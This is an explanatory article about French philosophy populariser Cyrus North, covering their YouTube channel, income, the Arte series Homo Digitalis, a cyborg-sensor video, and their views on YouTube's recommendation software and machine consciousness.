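# Cyrus North on artificial intelligence and consciousness

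## Who Cyrus North is and how the channel explains philosophy

Cyrus North is a French video maker who became known for explaining philosophy on YouTube. The French call this kind of work *vulgarisation* (popularisation), which means explaining specialist knowledge to a general audience. North came to it from a business school rather than a philosophy department. They opened their channel, also called Cyrus North, in 2013 and later widened it to personal, social and technological subjects. In 2017 they appeared in *Homo Digitalis*, a web series about technology and the future of humanity from the Franco-German broadcaster Arte.

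The technological subjects include questions about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks which otherwise call for human thought, such as conversation or planning. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and machine consciousness is the possibility that a computer system has experiences of its own. Solving a problem is different from having an experience. Suppose someone with a toothache types their symptoms into a medical program, and it correctly identifies an abscess under the tooth. The program has done some of a dentist's thinking, but the correct diagnosis does not settle whether it feels anything.

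### From business school to YouTube

North has told the story of the channel in two long interviews. The first was for *La création sur YouTube en question face aux logiques d'éditorialisation*, a master's thesis at CELSA, Sorbonne University's communication school, for which Montet (2018) interviewed seven French popularisers about their relations with YouTube. Montet thanks one of them only as "Cyrus" but identifies Cyrus in the introduction as the creator of the philosophy channel Cyrus North. The second appeared in late 2020 in *YouTubeurs & YouTubeuses à suivre pour 2021*, a supplement to the magazine Society made in partnership with YouTube. The journalist Anton Stolper interviewed North, then 30, alongside Benjamin Brillaud, who runs the history channel Nota Bene. YouTube had an interest in how its creators came across, and Stolper does not challenge North on any particular video,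 but the two interviews agree closely on North's beginnings.

North took a science baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam, and then entered a *prépa HEC*, an intensive program that prepares students for business school entrance exams. They had discovered philosophy in their last year of school and studied much more of it in the preparatory classes. North found business school in Bordeaux disappointing by comparison, telling Stolper that the brain got less exercise there. During a gap-year internship at the video game company Ubisoft, they missed both philosophy and making things. North had acted in advertisements as a child and had been making sketches and holiday films since their teens.

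Other YouTubers prompted North to start the channel. North once ran into Norman, a hugely popular French YouTube comedian, in a nightclub and wondered what Norman had that they lacked. North then decided to be a Norman of philosophy, someone who talks about Kant where Norman talks about James Bond (or ping-pong, in the 2020 version of the story). They also had in mind a philosophical version of *C'est pas sorcier*, a French television programme that explained science. North was tired of lectures and broadcasts in which old people spoke in complicated jargon, and wanted a big brother or friend to simply chat with about philosophy.

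North told Montet that he aimed to pass on knowledge while entertaining people, so that viewers learn a little something without feeling that they are learning. The channel called this "Braintertainment". Hutin reproduces the label under the heading of philosophy in *Les chaînes YouTube culturelles et scientifiques francophones*, an annotated list on the French culture ministry's website of more than 350 channels.

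The format closest to the original idea is *Coup de phil*, a pun on the French for a phone call. Viewers complained most often that the episodes were too short for North to go into any depth. North refused to make them longer, and told Montet that people who wanted something longer could watch Arte. By 2018 they thought of *Coup de phil* as a recipe whose ingredients were known to work together, and used the word "creation" only for one-off films.

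North told Montet that a good artist is a good marketer, and that marketing means making things attractive by telling stories. Their example was Nietzsche, who in North's view owes some of his fame to his punchlines. Instead of announcing a deconstruction of morality, Nietzsche spoke of philosophising with a hammer, because he was smashing concepts. This is a fair sample of how North explains a philosopher. They replace a technical phrase with a memorable image and briefly give the reason for the image, but they leave out the argument, in this case why Nietzsche thought those concepts should be smashed. North also says an attractive title and thumbnail are part of the job, with or without an algorithm, so the title of a North video is weak evidence of what North thinks about its subject.

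### Wider subjects and a growing audience

North told Society that in the early years people came mainly for the content, which was philosophy. By late 2020, a North video might cover a philosopher, how badly North had coped after a break-up, or the dolphins that fishing boats kill in the Bay of Biscay. North was pleased that viewers had followed the channel beyond philosophy, and thought of them more as company in whatever currently interested North than as fans. *Cyrus North*, a profile by the agency We Are Minds, lists similar later themes, including introspection, sociology, personal development, news and new technologies.

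Another format, *T'imagines si* ("Imagine if"), began as a video series and also became a board game, which Marabout published in 2017. Hutin explains that players have to imagine the consequences of impossible situations. Philosophers use thought experiments in much the same way, and a person can work through one without believing that its premise is true or even likely.

The audience figures come from different years and do not all count the same thing:

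| When | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | about 280,000 channel subscribers, working back from North's remark that 140,000 views equalled half of them | Montet |
| Late 2020 | 500,000 followers | Society |
| Undated | more than 800,000 subscribers across all platforms | We Are Minds |

The agency also says North has more than 90,000 followers outside YouTube. If both of its figures date from the same time, that would leave roughly 700,000 on YouTube, but the profile is promotional and undated, so the last reliable subscriber count is still the one from late 2020. North said in 2020 that the audience was between 18 and 35, and that the followers on Instagram, Twitter, Twitch and YouTube were different people. According to We Are Minds, 42% of the YouTube subscribers are between 18 and 24.

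### Sources, teachers and L'Antisèche

Stolper asked both YouTubers whether their work resembled journalism. Brillaud thought it came close. North was more reserved, saying that some of it looks similar but that a journalist who watched them at work would call it a shambles. Journalists have a professional code, whereas North publishes on their own channel. North says that they and Brillaud always take care to check their sources, but that nobody obliges them to and there is no organization to tell them if they breach professional ethics.

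This answer is candid, but it asks viewers to trust a habit rather than a procedure. Hutin raises the same difficulty about educational channels in general, asking whether the creator used sources and whether the video's description cites them. Hutin's entry on North answers neither question, and the document states that a listing is not an endorsement.

North is firmer about teaching. "We will never be teachers," they told Society, because a teacher knows more and has a different task, which is to take a pupil from one point to another. North wants to introduce a subject or provide something like a revision sheet. They point out that *révision* means a second viewing, so there must have been a first. Some pupils comment under the videos that five minutes covered what took three weeks in class. North replies that without those three weeks, the pupils would have understood nothing of the five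 minutes. Hutin agrees, and recommends such videos for catching pupils' interest, starting a discussion or adding to a lesson, but never for replacing the lesson.

L'Antisèche ("the crib sheet") puts this division of labour into practice. North devised the channel in 2017 and launched it with other creators and teachers to help pupils revise for the baccalauréat and the *brevet*, the exam at the end of lower secondary school. According to *ÉduTubeurs à vos côtés pour la rentrée* (2020), YouTube's promotional booklet for the new school year, teachers help to devise the scripts and films and approve the content, while video makers ensure that pupils will want to watch. North sees the team's need for teachers to write the scripts as proof that its members are not teachers themselves.

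By the time of the booklet, L'Antisèche had 509,000 subscribers and nearly 25 million views, about as many as North's own channel. These figures measure reach. North's claim that L'Antisèche has helped thousands of people pass the baccalauréat rests instead on thanks from former pupils, in the street and in comments, and people who watched and failed have less reason to get in touch. North also says that it is hard to remember much after a YouTube video. North's old philosophy teacher wrote to say that the philosophy videos were excellent and that she showed them in class.

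The arrangement with teachers applies to L'Antisèche. For the main channel, where a video on AI would appear, North mentions only their own checking, not outside approval.

### Income and the pull of the platform

North compares a YouTuber's income to an octopus, with many arms that together add up to a living. In the Society interview they name:

- advertising before and during videos;
- donations, either through one-off crowdfunding or regularly through sites such as Patreon and Tipeee;
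- product placement, inside a video or as a whole video, with the Louvre and the lens maker Essilor as North's own examples;
- merchandise, from T-shirts to the board game;
- paid acting in other people's projects, such as *Homo Digitalis*.

YouTube advertising brought in very little in 2018. North told Montet that it did not even cover the rent, and that with five videos since January, income from placements would hardly have been enough to live on either. Making videos for companies brought in more and paid for an office, an editor, a writer, a part-time animator and an intern. North and another YouTuber were by then also building a new outlet modelled on the American site Vox. North openly enjoyed the business side, but the projects that paid for the channel also took time away from it.

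Montet's main question was whether YouTube's recommendation algorithm shapes what popularisers make. North was a good person to ask because mathematics had been their favourite subject, they had worked with audience data at Ubisoft, and they liked finding out how such systems work. According to North, YouTube first ranked videos by clicks, then by how long people watched each one, and then by how long people stayed on the site afterwards. A video that leads to ten hours of further viewing therefore ranks above one that leads to ten minutes, even if the second draws fifteen times as many clicks. North gave this account in 2018 as an outsider, having pieced it together from public information, the trade press and conversations with other creators.

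North added that YouTube's staff do not know exactly what goes on inside the system, because machine learning produces lines of code automatically. Machine learning mostly adjusts numbers inside a program rather than writing new code, but North is right that the people who build such a system may not fully understand how it works.

North first said they were almost tempted to answer "zero" when asked how much the algorithm influenced their work. They knew it favored two videos a week and an occasional livestream, but did neither. When Montet asked again near the end of the interview, North said that they did take the algorithm into account, though it would not drastically change the content. The rest of the conversation better supports the second answer. North had designed *T'imagines si* to be quick to make and to attract masses of comments, so that YouTube would rank it well, and only later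 slowed it down by inviting guests. They also described a kind of anxiety about not publishing, because a two-month gap means fewer views for the next video. *Cyborg*, a film that took a lot of work and came out after three months without publishing, reached only 140,000 views.

North found it unfair that the same rules apply to a video that takes a day to make and one that takes three months, but did not entirely blame YouTube. North said the site is too big for anything except robots to manage, and asked how anyone could get an artificial intelligence to understand that a video took three months. The remark is about what sorting software can detect, not whether such software could have experiences.

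North also thought viewers should admit that they, and not only the platform, are responsible for what succeeds. If video diaries do well, in North's view, it is because people love them. North briefly wished for an algorithm that could recognise craftsmanship, then took the wish back, reasoning that what counts is that people get good content, and that how hard the maker worked is the maker's problem. Montet describes the way popularisers talk about creation on YouTube as ambivalent, and North's answers fit that description.

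### Where a populariser's authority comes from

Video makers without a professional body behind them need another source of credibility, and the press can provide one. Blanchard (2025), in *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube*, collected 176 French newspaper and magazine articles from March 2016 to April 2022 that mention any of fourteen amateur science channels. He counted words and word pairs with text-analysis software, examined how the articles describe each person's background and skills, and sorted the articles by the role the video maker plays in them. The video maker serves as a link to another subject or event in 63 articles, and as an expert who steers or settles a question in 54. Another 38 articles mention video makers in passing, 17 are about them, and 4 use them as witnesses.

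Blanchard identifies two figures in this material. The "enlightening" figure draws authority from degrees, experience and recognition. The "inspiring" figure is a young, passionate, funny amateur who frees knowledge from a dusty institution. Journalists contrast this second figure with television, which they present as worn out, and praise plain language as the cure for jargon. They also stress how much the video makers resemble their viewers.

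North's channel is not in the sample, which consists almost entirely of natural-science channels, so the counts can't be applied to it. North still clearly resembles the second figure. Society introduces North as someone who tackled philosophy as they would with a friend, and North's own story about old people and their jargon follows the same pattern as the articles Blanchard describes. A likeable tone can make an explanation easier to follow, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct. The first figure also appears in We Are Minds' description of *Homo Digitalis*, which gives North the roles of presenter and "intellectual surety". The latter is an expert's role, though North says their higher education was in business.

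## Artificial intelligence and consciousness in North's work

### Homo Digitalis

*Homo Digitalis* came out on 18 October 2017, in seven episodes, on Arte's YouTube account and on the websites of Arte and the Bavarian broadcaster BR. BR's other partners, according to Found Remote's *New digital series explores the future of humans in the age*, were the Austrian broadcaster ORF and the production company Bilderfest. The series covers friendship, health, work and leisure. The descriptions on TheTVDB, a database of television programmes, differ quite a lot from one language to another:

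| Language | Questions about the future | People named |
|---|---|---|
| German | Will we have virtual friends, prefer sex with robots to the real thing, and hack our own bodies? | None |
| English | Will our brains stop thinking without a computer? Will we prefer digital sex and turn our bodies into machines? | Helen Fares |
| French | Will most of our friends and lovers be virtual, and will we be able to hack our own bodies? | Cyrus North and Helen Fares |

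Fares carries out the experiments. According to the English description, she meets virtual friends and learns to steer a drone with her brain and hack her own DNA, while experts in the United States, Japan and Britain provide context. Ars Electronica's *Homo Digitalis* calls her the chief protagonist. Her tour starts at the Ars Electronica Futurelab in Linz, Austria, a filming location and the scientific partner of the series. Christopher Lindinger, speaking for the lab in an interview with Ars Electronica, said Christina Miethge and Nils Otte's production team had contacted them. The experts come from futurology, the study of possible futures, which is a different field from the study of consciousness.

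The series came with an interactive test that people could take on a website or with a chatbot. At the end, they learned their "personal future". The English description also calls the series a scientific experiment, but people who choose to take a test about their digital future are probably keener on technology than most, so their answers would be a poor guide to what the public thinks.

None of the three descriptions raises the subject of machine consciousness. Their questions are about what happens to the human, and even the drone experiment is about what a person's brain can control.

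Virtual friends are the topic closest to AI and consciousness. The German question, whether we will have them at all, is easy to answer now because companion chatbots are ordinary consumer products. The French question, whether our friends and lovers will be *mainly* virtual, is harder to answer with a yes. Counting the users of companion apps would not settle it, since someone can talk to a chatbot every evening and still have more human friends than virtual ones. The count also would not show whether the chatbot has experiences. A lonely person may get comfort from a program that feels nothing, although some people would hesitate to call such a program a friend.

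### Presenter, guarantor or actor

Sources describe North's part in the series differently. In the French description, North and Fares accompany viewers together. We Are Minds calls North the presenter and "intellectual surety", apparently a translation of the French *caution intellectuelle*, someone whose presence vouches for a project's seriousness. North was more modest when talking to Society, and counted the series as paid work for a *comédien*, the French word for any actor, comic or not.

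These accounts are compatible. Most likely, North presented the series to French viewers, while Fares travelled and tried things out. The agency adds that Arte praised North as a go-between with younger people, which would explain why the broadcaster also wanted a French YouTuber when it already had a lead.

It matters whether North was speaking as themself. A question asked on screen, such as whether most of our lovers will one day be virtual, may be the presenter's or the scriptwriter's, and the title "actor" suggests it is the scriptwriter's. None of these accounts credits North with writing the series. "Intellectual surety" suggests more involvement, but an agency has an obvious reason to choose the grander title, and someone can vouch for a programme's seriousness without agreeing with every line.

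We Are Minds quotes North directly on one point, that the ethical implications of new digital technologies are "issues that are very close to my heart". There is no reason to doubt that North cares about these issues, but the quotation doesn't show what position North takes on any of them.

### Becoming a cyborg

North was certainly speaking for themself in *Je deviens un cyborg* ("I'm becoming a cyborg"), a video on their own channel. A cyborg is a person who has made a technological device part of their body. The video is almost certainly the *Cyborg* film they mentioned to Montet, which would mean it was out by June 2018. In the video's description, North says they had begun the adventure more than a year earlier and wanted to share the transformation and its effects, "if there are any", over several videos.

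The contents are known from Video Highlight's *JE DEVIENS UN CYBORG*, an automatic summary that is usable but not very reliable. At one point it has the actor Zac Efron standing in for an unavailable adviser called Selim, and then reports a conversation with Selim anyway. (The Efron part sounds like a joke that the software took literally.)

North starts from the idea that humans, North included, have never been content with what they are and probably never will be. North then introduces Neil Harbisson, an artist who cannot see colour and has an antenna on his head that lets him hear it through vibrations in the bone. North calls Harbisson the first cyborg in history and wanted to join the movement he started.

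North's own device is a small casing that vibrates whenever its wearer faces north. It closely matches the North Sense, made by the body-hacking group Cyborg Nest. According to Digital Trends' *Ready to become a cyborg?*, users attach the North Sense with body piercings, whereas the summary describes a device being inserted under North's skin without anaesthetic. Piercings seem more likely, since North thanks a Paris piercing and tattoo studio in the video description.

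North tested the device in New York. It needed calibrating away from metal and magnets, so they went to Bryant Park and turned around until it had found north. Later they walked in what felt like a straight line, but the device indicated that north was no longer straight ahead. North checked the compass on their phone and concluded they had drifted into a slight curve. They expected their body to trust the sensor eventually.

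Checking the sensor against a phone's compass was a weaker test than it looks, because both rely on the Earth's magnetic field and the same steel could mislead both at once. The conclusion may still be right. But the casing vibrated in the New York subway even when North was not facing north, and they suspected magnetic interference. If so, someone whose body had learned to trust the sensor would sometimes be wrong about direction and might not notice.

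Selim explained how engineers reduce such errors. Phones commonly contain three sensors for movement and direction:

- an accelerometer, which measures acceleration relative to the vertical;
- a gyroscope, which measures how fast the phone is turning;
- a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field along the phone's axes.

Each sensor measures one thing well and makes mistakes about others, so software combines their readings into a better estimate than any one sensor gives. If the magnetometer suddenly registers a quarter turn while the gyroscope registers none, the cause is probably a nearby piece of metal.

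Calling the device a new sense is also questionable. The wearer feels a buzz on the skin, which is ordinary touch conveying unusual information. It would be more like a new sense if, after months of wear, the wearer stopped noticing the buzz and simply felt where north was. North's remark about the body learning to trust the sensor hints at such a change, but a walk around New York is too short to test it, and the phrase "if there are any" suggests that North knew the effects were uncertain. This is the closest the video comes to discussing consciousness, and it concerns a human's experiences.

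North then wonders in the video whether we should be satisfied with what we are or embrace technology to the point of putting it in our bodies. Selim worries that such inventions will create inequality and upset what nature took millions of years to build. According to the summary, North also worries about inequality. North closes by pointing out that they wear glasses, which are not natural either, and that they are "supposed to see poorly".

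The example of glasses is a good reply to the worry that the casing is unnatural, because anyone who objects on that ground would have to object to glasses too, and hardly anyone does. But the example does not answer the worry about inequality. A critic could say that glasses restore an ability most people have, while the casing adds one that people lack, and that only the second kind of change threatens to leave others behind. North's opening premise that people are never satisfied does not help either, since it explains why they want new abilities but not whether they should have them.

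Even so, North's remark about glasses and decision to wear the device suggest sympathy for modifying the body. They are not a general defence of it, and they concern what people add to themselves rather than what computers might become.

### The software that recommends videos

North's plainest remarks about artificial intelligence come from the 2018 interview with Montet and concern YouTube's recommendation system. Montet suggested that recommending some videos and not others is a kind of editorial choice. North granted that it looks like one in practice, but called it a "non-choice". Once YouTube has set the software to keep people on the site, the software tries things, keeps what works and tries again. North thought it normal to want visitors to stay, and said it would have been much more of a choice to want everyone to leave the site aware of the planet's ecological problems.

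This doesn't quite work, because a business can still choose a goal that is normal for businesses, and North's ecological example shows that other goals were available. Although no employee has to pick the winning video, somebody decided the criteria the automated system uses to pick it. When Montet pressed the point, North corrected a detail about how the system ranks videos and did not return to the question of choice. North had also just mentioned that YouTube would become a media outlet, subject to different laws, if it made editorial decisions, which gives the company a good reason to prefer the word "non-choice".

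North was more persuasive about why YouTube keeps some details of the system secret. Creators noticed that videos rose in the rankings if viewers clicked the thumbs-up early on. Everyone began asking for a thumbs-up at the start, and some channels took off. Thumbs-up clicks had indicated something about what viewers liked, but now they also partly measured how insistently creators had asked. Publishing the other signals would invite the same problem.

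When explaining the system, North gives it lines to speak, such as "OK, we'll do this". This makes the process easy to follow, much like saying that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, and doesn't imply a belief about machine minds. North also uses "robots" loosely in this interview, to refer both to the automated systems that run YouTube and to Daft Punk, the masked musicians North admires for inventing such a good story about themselves.

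North told Montet that YouTube must not be the only intermediary between them and their audience, because "you can't give that power to YouTube". They had already lost Snapchat as a way to reach viewers. Their stories there used to get as many as 8,000 views and send a burst of people to each new video, but they stopped posting after an update ruined the app for them. So North also kept a newsletter with about 6,000 email addresses, which they would still have if Twitter and Instagram closed.
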